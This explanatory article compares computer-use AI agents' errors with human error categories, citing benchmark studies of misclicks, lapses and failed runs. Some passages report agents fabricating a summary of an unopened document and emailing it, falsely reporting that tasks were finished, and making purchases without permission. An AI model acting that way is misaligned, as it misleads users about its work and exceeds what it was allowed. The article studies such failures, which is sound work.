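# AI agents' errors at the computer: how they compare with human slips and what they say about reliability

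## What is a slip, and how does an AI agent use a computer?

A computer-use agent is a language model that carries out tasks on a computer by looking at screenshots and issuing clicks, keystrokes and often typed commands. Anthropic released an early one, based on its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model, to developers in October 2024. *Developing a computer use model*, Anthropic's announcement, describes two errors Claude made while staff were recording demonstrations for the launch. In one, Claude clicked something that stopped a long screen recording, and all the footage was lost. In the other, it left a coding demonstration and began to look through photos of Yellowstone National Park.

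People shared both episodes as jokes about human failings. Futurism's *Nature Lover* acknowledged that it is risky to anthropomorphise such systems, but then attributed the behaviour to boredom. Windows Central's *Anthropic shares hilarious demo of Claude AI ditching a coding prompt* quoted a user who said Claude has ADHD.

Anthropic published little evidence to support any diagnosis of these episodes. The announcement describes each one in a single sentence. A post on X from 22 October 2024 has much the same two sentences and adds a clip of the Yellowstone episode, in which Claude opens Google and browses the pictures. The announcement doesn't include a trajectory (the full record of an agent's observations and actions on one task), the instructions Claude was working from, or a cause. Anthropic wrote that Claude "accidentally" made the click that ended the recording, but this is a claim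 about what Claude was trying to do, which nobody can check from the announcement.

The system scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on ordinary computer software. The next-best model of its kind scored 7.7%, and people generally score 70–75%, though later agents have largely closed the gap with people. The system's errors are still a good place to start, because they raise the question of what sort of error an agent makes when it does something nobody asked for, and that question still applies. The answer matters in practice because the type of error affects how to manage the risk. Reason (1995) made this point about hospitals in *Understanding adverse events*, explaining that different types of error have different underlying mechanisms and call for different ways of managing risk.

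### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The usual vocabulary comes from two psychologists, Donald Norman and James Reason. Norman's *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981) defines a slip as an action that the person did not intend. In an example from a Dalhousie University teaching page, somebody has the right goal, closing a window, but clicks the maximise button instead.

A lapse is a failure of memory. For example, someone starts an internet search to check one detail in a document and, several pages later, cannot remember what the search was for. Norman classed such cases as a type of slip, which he called "loss of activation". Reason gave them their own name, but his 1990 definition, reproduced in the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* course, still covers both slips and lapses. Under that definition, both are failures in the execution or storage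 of an action sequence, whether or not the plan behind it was good.

A mistake is an error in a plan or in the beliefs behind it. Dalhousie University's *Classification of errors* gives the example of a user who tries to close a window by dragging it to the trash can. The user drags the window as intended but is wrong about how the system works.

Violations are different because the person breaks a rule on purpose. An office worker commits one by skipping the compulsory backup before an update because it takes twenty minutes. According to Reason (2008), in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, people who commit violations usually intend the breach but not the harm that sometimes follows. His interest in violations began with Chernobyl, where the operators made one serious slip, undershooting their target power level, and then deliberately shut down safety systems to finish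 a test. He adds that some violations are almost unavoidable because the rules leave no permitted way to do the job.

The size of the damage doesn't show which of these has happened. Reason (2008), in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, warns of a "false symmetry" between an error's causes and its effects. The same psychology may lead someone to switch on the kettle instead of the toaster, which is mildly embarrassing, or to work the wrong control at a nuclear plant, which can be catastrophic. Likewise, if Claude loses a recording, the loss is the same whether its click missed the target or hit it.

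Norman also tried to explain slips. He drew on roughly 1,000 incidents, about 200 from his own collection, and proposed that behaviour is controlled by schemas, organised units of knowledge that can each direct a sequence of actions. An intention activates a high-level schema, which activates lower-level ones, and each of those fires when the situation matches its trigger conditions well enough. Errors can occur because the match need not be exact. Norman gives the example of driving from the university to the fish store, by a route almost identical to his route home. If the schema for the turn-off to the store is not active enough at the junction, he drives home instead.

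This is a capture error, in which a stronger habit takes over from the intended action. As Norman puts it, "Pass too near a well-formed habit and it will capture your behavior." UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020) gives a familiar example, in which you close a document after an hour of editing, a dialogue box asks whether to close without saving, and you click Yes without thinking.

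In a description error, a person performs the right action on the wrong object. It happens when the mental description of the target is too vague to single it out. In one of Norman's examples, a person wanted to press the tab key, a large bar at the top of the keyboard, but hit the space bar, a large bar at the bottom.

A mode error is an action that would have been correct if the machine had been in the state the person thought it was in. Most of Norman's examples involve computers. In one experimental text editor, a user who tried to insert the word "edit" while the program was waiting for commands would destroy the entire manuscript and then lose the normal means of undoing the damage.

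Mode errors are a borderline case in this scheme. Norman counts them as slips, though he grants that the intention, the choice of act and the execution are all correct and only the reading of the situation is wrong. That is close to what Reason calls a mistake. The case matters for AI agents because their picture of the screen is often out of date.

### A substitute for intention

All of these definitions compare an action with an intention. Reason makes this explicit with three questions. Did the person intend to act? If not, the action was involuntary and does not count as an error. Did the actions go as planned? If not, it was a slip or a lapse. Did the actions, carried out as planned, achieve what the person wanted? If not, it was probably a mistake. Norman also depended on intentions. For his collection, he used only slips that the person or an onlooker had written down immediately,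 with the person's thoughts recorded as fully as possible.

A language model gives no such note, or none that an investigator should take at face value. But the trajectory usually contains two substitutes. The user's instruction states the goal, and the agent's written reasoning, which most agents produce before they act, states the next step. *PACT* (2026), a method for training agents on graphical interfaces, relies on the same comparison to separate planning errors from what it calls an "execution gap", where the agent's text contains a valid plan for the next step but the action that follows fails to carry it out. This gap is about the closest equivalent to Norman's slip that a log can show.

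The four categories apply to AI agents as follows. In the examples, a user has asked an agent to archive last year's invoices and leave this year's alone.

| Error | Sign in the trajectory | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The action departs from the plan that the agent has just written | The plan names the Archive button and the click lands on Delete |
| Lapse | An instruction, fact or step that the agent had earlier is missing from its later plans | The agent records that it has finished a folder and later starts on the same folder again |
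| Mistake | The action matches the plan, and the plan rests on a wrong assumption | The plan treats the date on which a file last changed as the date of the invoice |
| Violation | The action breaks an instruction that the agent still has | The reasoning repeats that this year's invoices are off limits, and the agent archives them to clear the folder |

Motive is central to Reason's account of violations. The entry for violations leaves it out because a log does not record motive, though it can show whether the instruction was still present.

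The lost screen recording could fit any of the four categories. It was a slip if Claude named a different button in its reasoning but clicked the recorder's stop control. It was a mistake if Claude took the recorder for a stray program and proposed to close it. If Claude had been told earlier to leave the recorder alone, the click was a lapse if that instruction had since dropped out of its input, and a violation if it had not. Anthropic's word "accidentally" fits a slip best, but all four would look the same on video.

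Written reasoning is an imperfect stand-in for an agent's intention. *PACT* warns that a model can bring its plan and action into closer agreement by changing the plan to justify a wrong action, and that an agent can carry out a flawed plan with perfect consistency. Developers can also switch the reasoning off, and Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) suggests doing so, on some models, for simple and well-defined workflows where speed matters most. The agent's actions can then be compared only with the user's instruction. That comparison can show that something went wrong, but rarely whether it was a slip or a mistake.

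### From screenshot to click

An agent consists of a model and an ordinary program around it. The developer provides the computer, as Willison (2024) pointed out in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability*. The program sends the model the user's instruction and a screenshot. The model returns only text, typically some reasoning followed by a request for an action, such as a click at certain coordinates, some typing or a command. The program carries out the action, takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model along with the earlier exchanges. This repeats until the model stops requesting actions.

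*Claude Controls Computers* lists three tools the model could use in 2024: the computer (screen, mouse and keyboard), a text editor and a command line. Anthropic's current documentation, *Computer use tool*, lists 17 functions for the screen, mouse and keyboard alone, including one that zooms in on part of the screen.

To click on something, the model has to turn a description such as "the Save button" into a pair of coordinates, a step that researchers call grounding. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this by counting how many pixels the cursor had to move across and down, and Anthropic says that training it to count accurately was critical. The coordinates refer to the image that the model received, which is often smaller than the real screen, so the program has to scale them up. For example, if the screen measures 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and the image 1,280 by 720, the program has to multiply each coordinate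 by 1.5, and a click that the model places at (600, 400) belongs at (900, 600). If the developer forgets the scaling, that click lands 300 pixels too far left and 200 too high, and other clicks also land too far up and to the left.

This is a slip by the test above, because the plan is correct but the click lands in the wrong place. Yet the cause is a missing line in the developer's code, which has no counterpart in Norman's theory of competing schemas. Shrinking the image also makes small targets nearly vanish. A checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 3,840-pixel-wide screen is only about 5 pixels wide in a 1,280-pixel-wide image.

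When Claude clicks the wrong element entirely, Anthropic says the likely causes are an ambiguous instruction ("click Submit" on a page with several such buttons) and similar-looking elements close to the target. These conditions are very nearly those of Norman's description error, in which the description of the target fits more than one object. But a list of likely causes cannot show whether anything inside the model works like a schema.

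### What the agent misses and what it loses

An AI agent sees the screen as a series of screenshots, while a person can watch it continuously. In 2024, Anthropic compared the agent's view to a flipbook and warned that Claude could miss short-lived actions or notifications. If a message appears after one screenshot and disappears before the next, the model receives no record of it.

Delay also causes errors between the screenshot and the click. *NaturalGAIA* (2025), a benchmark of long tasks on graphical interfaces, traces some failures on mobile devices to the time the model needs to produce its answer. The interface may have changed by then, for instance because a pop-up has appeared, and the agent performs a precise action based on the old screen. In Norman's terms this is closest to a mode error, since the action suits the situation in the screenshot but not the current one. However, a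 person who types into an editor in the wrong mode could usually have checked the mode first, whereas the agent had no image of the change when it chose where to click.

To save time, developers can let an agent act for longer between screenshots. Anthropic has tested tools that let Claude send several actions in one batch, with no screenshot in between, and cautions that if an early action misses, the rest of the batch runs on outdated assumptions. Screenshots can also leave things out. For example, certain drop-down menus belong to the operating system and do not appear in a capture of the browser page, so the agent can seem to fail at a simple menu that it cannot see.

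Older screenshots disappear because space is limited. A model can take into account only a certain amount of text and images at one time. Developers call this limit the context window and measure it in tokens, the small units into which the model's input is divided. One screenshot takes up roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens. Anthropic estimates that a window of 200,000 tokens, which also has to hold the instructions, the tool definitions and the text so far, can fill up in well under 100 screenshots, which means well under 100 actions if the agent takes one screenshot per action.

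The program therefore throws images away. With Anthropic's suggested starting settings, it waits until there are more than 28 screenshots, then replaces 25 of the older ones with a short placeholder and keeps the latest few. The model loses any order number or warning that was visible only in one of the removed images, unless it wrote the information down. Anthropic considers this acceptable for tasks of up to about 50 actions. For longer tasks, it recommends having a model summarise the whole history from time to time and continuing from the summary. In its sample prompt for the summary, Anthropic tells the model to keep all user instructions word for word, because an agent that loses them will drift from the task.

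An agent that repeats a finished step after part of its history has been cleared has had something like a lapse, but it forgets differently from a person. Reason describes people losing an intention gradually. They stand in front of an open drawer, sensing that they came for something, and often remember it shortly afterwards. What an agent loses depends on a rule the developer wrote or on what a summary happened to leave out, and no later cue will restore an image that the program no longer sends.

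Anthropic advises developers to log every action together with its screenshot, and this log remains available after information has left the agent's context window. If the developer also keeps what the program sent to the model at each step, an investigator can check whether an instruction the agent broke was still in its context when it acted, and so tell a lapse from a violation. With people, investigators usually have to rely on the person's own account to make that distinction.

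## What kinds of error do agents make at a computer?

Several research groups have counted the errors in agents' logs, but a run that a benchmark records as failed doesn't always contain an error by the agent. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 recorded failures from five public benchmarks and concluded that 23 of the verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 of these cases, the agent had done what the task asked and the automatic check rejected the result. On WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, one agent correctly listed the five of the top ten posts about books that recommended a single book, but was marked as failing. In the other seven cases, the task was broken. One OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. On AssistantBench, where agents look things up on the live web, a search for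 a restaurant ended at a CAPTCHA.

The 15.3% is a rough figure, because with a sample of this size the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 22%. It also depends on who judges the runs. When two models and two groups of people independently labelled 104 of them, their estimates ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. Dong and colleagues also sampled only failures, so their audit can't show how many recorded successes were really failures. Such false successes may be the more common problem when a model does the scoring. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges of agents' work. The models were far more likely to accept a failed run in which the agent had declared success than to reject a successful one.

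### Tracing a failure to one step

In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) traced each of 619 failed runs to a single step. They gave six agents 100 long tasks on a simulated computer belonging to Michael Scott, the manager in the sitcom *The Office*. Most runs involve several applications, such as email, a bank, a shop and a calendar, and they average about 60 steps.

Hu and colleagues looked for the root cause of each failed run. They define this as the earliest action that the agent does not undo and without which the task could still have succeeded. A wrong click that the agent later corrects is not a root cause.

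To find that step, they built each task as a chain of operations and had a program execute the chain beforehand, which gave them the correct value at every point. In one task, the agent had to order a trophy for each of the ten award categories in a document. EvoCUA-32B, an open model, counted nine categories, set the quantity to nine and placed the order. The mistake took effect when the order went through, but the count was the first value to differ from the program's, so the miscount is the root cause.

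Ten annotators, all graduate students in AI, then marked the root cause, the type of error and the first step at which the error became visible. Across the runs, the median gap between the root cause and the visible error was 17 steps. In one run, the user asked for his usual order from Sweetgreen, a salad chain. Kimi-K3 failed to open the order history at step 3 and carried on without it, but the error became visible only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished.

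This procedure makes the failures look tidier than they would in the raw logs. The software drops a run if it can't identify a root cause or if its confidence in the error type is below 0.7, so failures that are hard to classify are probably under-represented. Experts also repaired unrelated mistakes that came before the root cause, so each run has exactly one root cause.

Hu and colleagues sorted the root causes into 12 types in four groups. Planning and perception errors together account for 57.3%, termination errors for 23.5%, and execution errors, which include misdirected clicks, for 19.1%. The right-hand column of the table is an addition to their scheme and applies the test for logs described earlier, which compares each action with the plan the agent just wrote.

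| Group | Error type | Share of root causes | Nearest human category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Fabricated data | 9.1% | None fits well |
| Planning | Wrong scope (for example, the wrong year) | 8.1% | Mistake |
| Planning | Misunderstood objective | 3.9% | Mistake |
| Perception | Ineffective action | 12.6% | Depends on the cause |
| Perception | Misjudged progress | 9.7% | Lapse or mistake |
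| Perception | Misread state of the computer | 8.0% | Mistake or mode error |
| Perception | Misread detail | 5.8% | Mistake |
| Execution | Wrong interface element | 7.3% | Slip or mistake |
| Execution | Grounding failure | 6.0% | Slip |
| Execution | Typing or parameter error | 5.8% | Slip or mistake |
| Termination | Ran out of permitted actions | 12.7% | Depends on the cause |
| Termination | Stopped too early | 10.8% | Lapse or mistake |

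Weaker agents probably dominate these numbers. Hu and colleagues cut the failed runs at various points to make 2,250 test cases, and 1,867 (83%) come from three open models. On the benchmark that supplied the source tasks, these models completed between 5% and 18% of tasks in at least one of three tries. GPT 5.5 completed 85% and contributed only 69 test cases. The shares combine results from all six agents, so they could be quite different for the strongest ones.

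Still, a separate count supports the same conclusion. Dong and colleagues classified the 122 failures in their audit that the agent caused, also by the earliest decisive error. They attributed 13.9% to execution and grounding, though they studied different tasks and agents. Their finer distinctions deserve less trust because the two models that labelled the failures agreed only moderately on the type of error, with a kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

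### Where the human categories fit

Grounding failures are the clearest slips. The agent identifies the right target but clicks, drags or types somewhere else. Wrong scope and misunderstood objectives are, in most cases, just as clearly mistakes. One task asked for the wages on the most recent tax return the user had filed for an earlier year. The page showed returns for 2024 and 2023. EvoCUA-32B's click worked as intended, but it opened the 2023 return instead of the 2024 one.

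Choosing the wrong interface element can be a slip or a mistake. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, another open model, had to create five events with invitations in HooliCalendar, a web application. It opened the computer's own Calendar program and created all five there, so none of them reached the shared calendar and nobody received an invitation. If the model named HooliCalendar in its reasoning, this was a slip, much like Norman's description error, because "calendar" fits both icons. If the model thought the local program was the right one, it was a mistake. Typing errors can also be slips or mistakes, depending on whether the plan contained the correct text.

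Misreading the state of the computer is the borderline case, which Norman and Reason classify differently. In one run, EvoCUA-32B tried to type a command into a terminal, but the command never arrived and the terminal showed an empty prompt. The agent described the command as still running and waited 96 times in a row, until it had used up its permitted actions. Waiting would have been a sensible plan if the command had been running, so this counts as a mistake under the test for logs. Norman would probably call it a mode error, which is a kind of slip.

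Misjudged progress and early stopping can each be a lapse or a mistake. The agents in this study kept only the 20 most recent steps, and the labels don't show whether those steps still included the evidence of unfinished work.

Fabrication fits the human error categories worst. One task told GPT 5.5 to open a document about a team morale project, summarise it and email the summary to a colleague for sign-off. The agent never opened the document. It made up a work plan, collaborators and a deadline of 26 June, and emailed them. It is hard to call this a mistake, because a person who summarises an unopened document normally knows that they haven't read it. The instruction to open the document was still in the agent's input, so the omission could count as a violation by the test for logs. But "violation" suggests that the agent decided to skip the step, and the log contains no evidence of such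 a decision.

Two of the largest types describe how a run looked rather than why it failed. In one "ineffective action" case, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B reached the final page of a trophy order and clicked the same spot more than 60 times without placing the order. This could have started as a slip, if the click missed the button, or as a mistake, if the agent was wrong about what the button did. The other type, running out of permitted actions, is even less specific. These two types make up 25.3% of the root causes, and no mapping onto human categories can account for those failures.

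Slips account for about 6% of root causes if only grounding failures count as slips, and about 19% if all execution errors do. Some of the ineffective actions may also be slips.

### Two other ways of sorting errors

Sun and colleagues use four categories that look much closer to the human ones: reasoning and planning, action, perception, and memory. Reasoning and planning errors correspond roughly to mistakes, action errors to slips, and memory errors to lapses. Perception errors don't fit neatly, because human error types depend on what happened to the person's intention, and a misread screen may lead to a bad plan or spoil the execution of a good one.

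Sun and colleagues collected 1,019 runs on web, mobile, Ubuntu and Windows systems, of which 57% failed. Annotators tagged 86% of the failed runs with a reasoning or planning error. This figure is not directly comparable with the 21.2% for planning in Hu and colleagues' count, because Sun and colleagues' annotators could attach several labels to one run, while Hu and colleagues chose a single starting point. If an agent misreads a number (a perception error) and then fails to question an implausible result (a reasoning error), Sun and colleagues could tag both errors, but Hu and colleagues would record only the misreading.

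Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fara-1.5*, describe a family of small web agents from Microsoft and sort agents' errors into six categories:

- selection errors, such as choosing the wrong product or ignoring a stated limit;
- hallucinations, where the agent's claims contradict the evidence or have none behind them;
- execution and strategy errors, mainly unfinished work;
- critical point errors, such as making a purchase without permission;
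- side effects that the user did not ask for;
- tool interaction errors, including clicks that miss.

Hu and colleagues count wrong clicks and typing as "execution" errors, while Awadallah and colleagues put them under tool interaction. Most of the selection errors and hallucinations in Awadallah and colleagues' scheme are mistakes. In one run, a user asked for research jobs in Madison, Wisconsin, and the agent's list of five included one in nearby Verona. Unfinished work could be a lapse or a mistake, and an unauthorised purchase comes closest to a violation. The scheme has no category for memory.

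On Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on real websites, an agent built on GPT-5.4 had execution and strategy errors in 82.4% of the runs counted, tool interaction errors in 34.8%, hallucinations in 24.7% and selection errors in 18.1%. The same agent completed 83.4% of the tasks, so the error percentages almost certainly cover only runs in which an error turned up. A model assigned the error labels, and one run could have several.

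This scheme separates two kinds of slip that the others merge. In the first, the agent says it will do one thing and issues a command for another. This happened in 0.3% to 2.6% of runs across three benchmarks and four agents. In the second, the agent identifies the right target but gives coordinates that miss it, which happened in 17.1% to 46.8% of runs. Many of the slips in Norman's collection are of the first kind, such as driving home instead of to the fish store. Agents seem to make few slips of that kind and many more of the second, though this is based on a model's classification of their logs.

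Missed clicks are common, but they seldom cause a task to fail. Grounding errors were the root cause of 6.0% of the failures in Hu and colleagues' count and of 9 of the 122 in Dong and colleagues' audit. Such errors probably do little damage because the agent often tries again and hits the target, or the stray click lands on empty space. The comparison is loose because the tasks and agents differ, but it suggests that counting every missed click would exaggerate how often poor aim leads to failure.

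### Why a click misses

The first thing that can go wrong is that the model picks the wrong position on the screen. Grounding benchmarks test for this by giving a model a screenshot and a description, such as "the Save button", and checking whether the position it returns is on the right element. Fara1.5-27B, the largest model in the Microsoft family, scores 94.4% on ScreenSpot-v2, which covers ordinary mobile, desktop and web screens. It scores 71.3% on OSWorld-G Refined, which covers a wide range of desktop applications and includes requests for elements that are not there. Fara1.5-27B is a fairly small open model, and larger systems may do better.

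Even a model with a high score for click accuracy can miss at least once in many of its runs, because one task can take many clicks. Fara1.5-9B scores 94.0% on ScreenSpot-v2, and it made 12 clicks in one successful hotel search. If each click had an independent 94% chance of landing correctly, the chance of 12 hits in a row would be 0.94^12, or about 48%. This is only a rough estimate, because real clicks vary in difficulty.

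Small targets are much harder. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which uses high-resolution screenshots of professional software, Fara1.5-27B scores 58.6%. Awadallah and colleagues raised this to 66.8% with a two-step method. The model first picks a rough region, the program crops the screenshot to it, and the model chooses the exact point in the enlarged picture.

A model can also learn to miss its target because grounding datasets, which pair descriptions of on-screen elements with their positions, contain some wrong positions. Awadallah and colleagues found that in parts of Jedi, an open dataset, seven out of ten examples gave the wrong position for the described element. They used another model to filter out these examples and those whose descriptions matched more than one element.

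A scaling error can also turn a model's correct answer into a wrong click, and the scaling needed depends on the units the agent uses for positions. In Hu and colleagues' study, Kimi-K3 gave positions in pixels on a screen 1,280 wide and 800 high, while EvoCUA-32B gave them on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid.

Suppose that the agent archiving last year's invoices uses the grid, on a screen of 1,280 by 800 pixels. Two buttons sit side by side in a toolbar near the top. Delete occupies the pixels from 215 to 285 across, and Archive those from 285 to 355. Both run from 24 to 56 down. The centre of Archive is at pixel (320, 40), and the model correctly returns the grid position (250, 50). The program should then calculate:

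- across: 250 × 1,280 ÷ 1,000 = 320
- down: 50 × 800 ÷ 1,000 = 40

If the developer assumes that the model returns pixels, the program skips this step and clicks at (250, 50), which is inside the Delete button. The agent names Archive in its reasoning and gives the right coordinates, but the program deletes the invoices.

Other clicks still land despite the same fault. A button of the same width centred 64 pixels from the left edge has a grid position of 50, so the faulty program clicks at pixel 50, which is 14 pixels off centre but still on the button. The horizontal error grows steadily towards the right of the screen. Someone reading the log would see the agent hit some buttons and miss others, and might call it careless, although the error follows a fixed rule.

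An outdated screenshot can cause the same accident. Suppose a side panel opens after the screenshot and pushes both buttons in the same toolbar 70 pixels to the right. Delete is now where Archive was, so a correctly converted click at (320, 40) hits Delete. Batched actions carry this risk too, and Hu and colleagues warned GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 not to batch clicks that depended on seeing an earlier result. They also turned off automatic updates and notifications so that they could replay each run exactly. This removes some of the pop-ups that move things around on an ordinary computer, so their 6.0% for grounding failures may be low for everyday use.

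An agent can type text in the wrong place even when the typing command uses no coordinates. In Fara1.5, for example, the command enters text wherever the cursor is active, so the agent has to make sure beforehand that this is the right field. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B got this wrong when it had to write a post on LockedIn, a simulated professional network. It opened the correct window and typed a suitable text, but the text box was not active, so the words went into the browser's search bar and the post stayed empty. The agent then typed the text again, with the same result.

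### Is a misclick like a slip of the hand?

When an agent types into the wrong field, its error is much like one people make. A person may type a password into a chat window that has just come to the front. Both errors have much the same cause, a wrong idea of which field will receive the text.

A misdirected click resembles a human slip mainly in its result. When a person hits Delete instead of Archive, the hand may have moved too far or the finger may have pressed too early. The person can see the pointer moving and often corrects it before clicking. An agent usually can't, because it sees a new screenshot only after the click. Fara1.5 has a separate command for moving the pointer, so it could check the position before clicking, but that would add a step to every click.

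A person whose hand slipped will probably hit the button on the next try, because the hand rarely makes the same movement twice. But if the conversion from grid to pixels is missing, an agent that returns the same coordinates will miss by the same distance every time. Agents do repeat failed actions, whatever caused the first failure. Repeating an action that had no effect was the most common error in Dong and colleagues' audit, accounting for 36 of the 122 genuine failures. In one of them, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results".

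The click that stopped Anthropic's screen recording may have had any of these causes, and each would need a different fix. Zooming in helps with small targets, and a fresh screenshot helps when the interface has moved. Neither corrects a conversion error, which a developer can find by having the agent click known points across the screen and checking whether the misses grow steadily from one side to the other.

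## Do people make the same errors on the same work?

An agent's wrong click or repeated step is hard to judge until somebody has watched people do similar work. For *Error handling in office work with computers* (1993), Brodbeck, Zapf and colleagues observed 198 clerical employees at 11 companies and seven small firms in Germany. They analysed 1,155 errors, nearly six per person, counting only those that two independent raters had classified in the same way. The employees spent about 10% of their computer time handling errors, or half an hour in a day with five hours of computer work.

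These numbers aren't directly comparable to an agent's failure rate. A benchmark usually counts tasks that end wrongly, while Brodbeck and colleagues counted errors along the way, many of which an employee could have fixed within seconds. Someone could make six errors in a morning and still finish every task correctly. The software has also changed a great deal since their study.

The causes are easier to compare. Zapf, Brodbeck and colleagues (1992), in *Errors in working with office computers*, tested a scheme for classifying office workers' errors. People go wrong because they know too little, choose unsuitable goals or plans, are interrupted, or misinterpret what the system shows them. Most of these causes have an obvious counterpart in agents' logs. For example, the agent that waited 96 times for a command that had never reached the terminal had misinterpreted what the system showed.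 Interruptions are harder to match. A phone call can make a person lose their place, and the closest equivalent for an agent is probably the removal of old screenshots.

### People and agents on the same 300 tasks

*OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) compares people and agents directly, on the same tasks under the same scoring. Its benchmark has 48 tasks on each of six platforms (Windows, Linux, macOS, iOS, Android and the web) and 12 workflows that combine a desktop computer with an Android phone. One macOS task is to create an account called "Emergency Fund" with an opening balance of $8,000 in a budgeting program, and one Windows task is to sign in to a shop and leave exactly two products in the cart.

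For 180 of the 300 tasks, Shen and colleagues used applications they had built, including a bank, a shop and a travel site, so that a wrong payment would cost nobody money. A program checks the saved data at the end of each run, so a document that looks finished on screen but was never saved counts as a failure.

The human participants had basic software skills and hadn't seen the tasks before. A typical task took them about 68 steps and a little over three minutes. They completed 77.3% of the tasks, compared with 68.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 66.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 58.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

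| Platform | People | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 78.4% | 62.5% | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Linux | 74.6% | 85.4% | 89.6% | 95.8% |
| macOS | 79.8% | 54.2% | 50.0% | 39.6% |
| iOS | 75.2% | 41.7% | 33.3% | 18.8% |
| Android | 72.6% | 81.3% | 77.1% | 66.7% |
| Web | 76.9% | 70.8% | 87.5% | 81.3% |
| Desktop and phone combined | 83.3% | 83.3% | 58.3% | 50.0% |

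The overall averages give the 12 combined workflows as much weight as the 48 tasks on each platform. If every task counts equally, people complete 76.5% of them, and the two leading agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, complete 201 and 200 tasks.

People failed nearly a quarter of these tasks, and the best agents failed about a third. The larger difference is in how much the results vary. People's success rates range from 72.6% to 83.3%, while Opus 5.5's range from 41.7% to 85.4%. Chance could explain most of the variation in the human results, because with 48 tasks a success rate of around 75% has a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points either way. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between the 41 tasks that Opus 5.5 completed on Linux and the 20 it completed on iOS.

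Some of the evenness in people's results comes from how Shen and colleagues built the benchmark. Their annotators compared how many steps a person would need on each platform and revised tasks that were much harder or easier than the rest. This evens out the difficulty for people but not necessarily for agents. Shen and colleagues point out that a calendar change may be simple in a desktop dialog but involve picker wheels and an on-screen keyboard on a phone. Practice may also matter, since developers have for years measured their agents on OSWorld, which mainly uses Linux.

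The conditions were not quite equal either. The agents received only the current screenshot and the three most recent steps with their screenshots, while a person could remember the whole task. The agents also had to use the mouse and keyboard rather than the command line, which Hu and colleagues say the strongest agents prefer when it is available. Without these restrictions, the agents would probably have done better.

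The human result also depends on who takes part. In *Some surprising differences between novice and expert errors in computerized office work* (1992), Prümper, Zapf and colleagues studied 174 clerical workers and measured how long each had worked with a computer separately from how many programs they knew. The distinction matters for OS-Omni because even a participant with decades of computer experience would have been new to the applications Shen and colleagues built. A bank clerk using the bank's own software might well do better than 77.3%.

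Two of the agents' failures look very much like human ones. In a banking task, an agent submitted the same transfer twice. In a travel task, an agent made five confirmed bookings, but one was a duplicate and one requested booking was missing, so counting the bookings would not have revealed the error.

A person who pays a bill twice has usually forgotten the first payment (a lapse, in the terms used earlier) or wrongly believes that it didn't go through (a mistake). The agent can make either error, with the same result. It may have had no record of the first transfer if that was more than three steps back. If the confirmation was still in its input, the agent misread or ignored it.

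Success rates can't show whether people and agents fail for the same reasons, or even on the same tasks. People and Opus 5.5 both succeed 83.3% of the time on the combined workflows, and Opus 5.5 fails two of the 12. Those two could be the workflows that people find hardest or ones that people almost never get wrong. Shen and colleagues suggest that people cope well with pop-up dialogs, unsaved work and small interface changes but are slower at repetitive data entry, and that agents have trouble with crowded screens and with confirming that their work has been saved. This is a general observation, and testing it would require records of the errors.

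### What players get wrong in unfamiliar games

Such records exist for a set of puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3. The games come without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked people to say everything they were thinking while they played. The recordings show what a player meant to do at the time, much like the notes Norman relied on for his collection of slips.

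Liu and colleagues compared 144 completed games by 64 people with 119 completed games by Claude and GPT models. The models played through three programs, VISTA, Schema and OPINE-World, which help them remember what they have seen and test ideas about the rules. The agents' written reasoning and notes took the place of speech.

| Error | People (144 games) | Agents (119 games) | Nearest human category |
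|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a false belief about the rules | 15 | 593 | Mistake |
| An attempt that fails to reach its goal | 1,002 | 822 | Usually a mistake |
| An input that differs from the intended one | 136 | 7 | Slip |

People made almost one slip per game, about 16 times the agents' rate. In one case, a participant clicked just outside a button, saw that nothing happened and clicked again in a slightly different spot. People had more opportunities to slip because they took about 950 actions per game, while agents averaged about 400 per game across all 250 runs, including unsuccessful ones. The extra actions account for only a small part of the difference in slips.

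Most of the difference in slips probably comes from how agents play the games. The games use simple coloured grids, and an agent sends each move as a command, so it can't hit the wrong key by accident. Missed clicks are common on real websites, where targets are smaller and the layout can change. An agent that hardly ever slips in a game may therefore slip often in a spreadsheet, so the games can't show whether people or agents slip more in office work.

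The difference in false beliefs is even larger, with agents holding about five per game and people about one in every ten games. One participant thought a shape had to enter another shape before its length could change, then discovered that clicking its white endpoint was enough. Liu and colleagues caution that agents write down their beliefs in notes and code, where a reader can check them, while people don't say everything they think.

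People also described the rules more vaguely. In half of the human games, the player described at least one rule without giving all the details, compared with 14.3% of the agents' games. One person said an enemy was following their path but not how far behind it was, while an agent gave five exact row positions for another enemy's patrol route. The agent's description contains more claims that could be false, even if the two players understand the game equally well. Agents may well form more false beliefs than people, but these counts almost certainly exaggerate the difference.

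Both samples contain only completed games, so they leave out people who gave up or ran out of time and agents that got stuck. These players may have made the most serious errors. People recovered from 91% of their failed attempts and agents from 89%, but high rates are to be expected when every game in the sample was completed.

Failure also means something different in a game, where trying a move to see what happens is a sensible way to learn the rules. Many of the failed attempts were partly experiments. An accounts clerk who learned a payment system this way would soon make harmful mistakes.

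### Are people's errors mostly slips?

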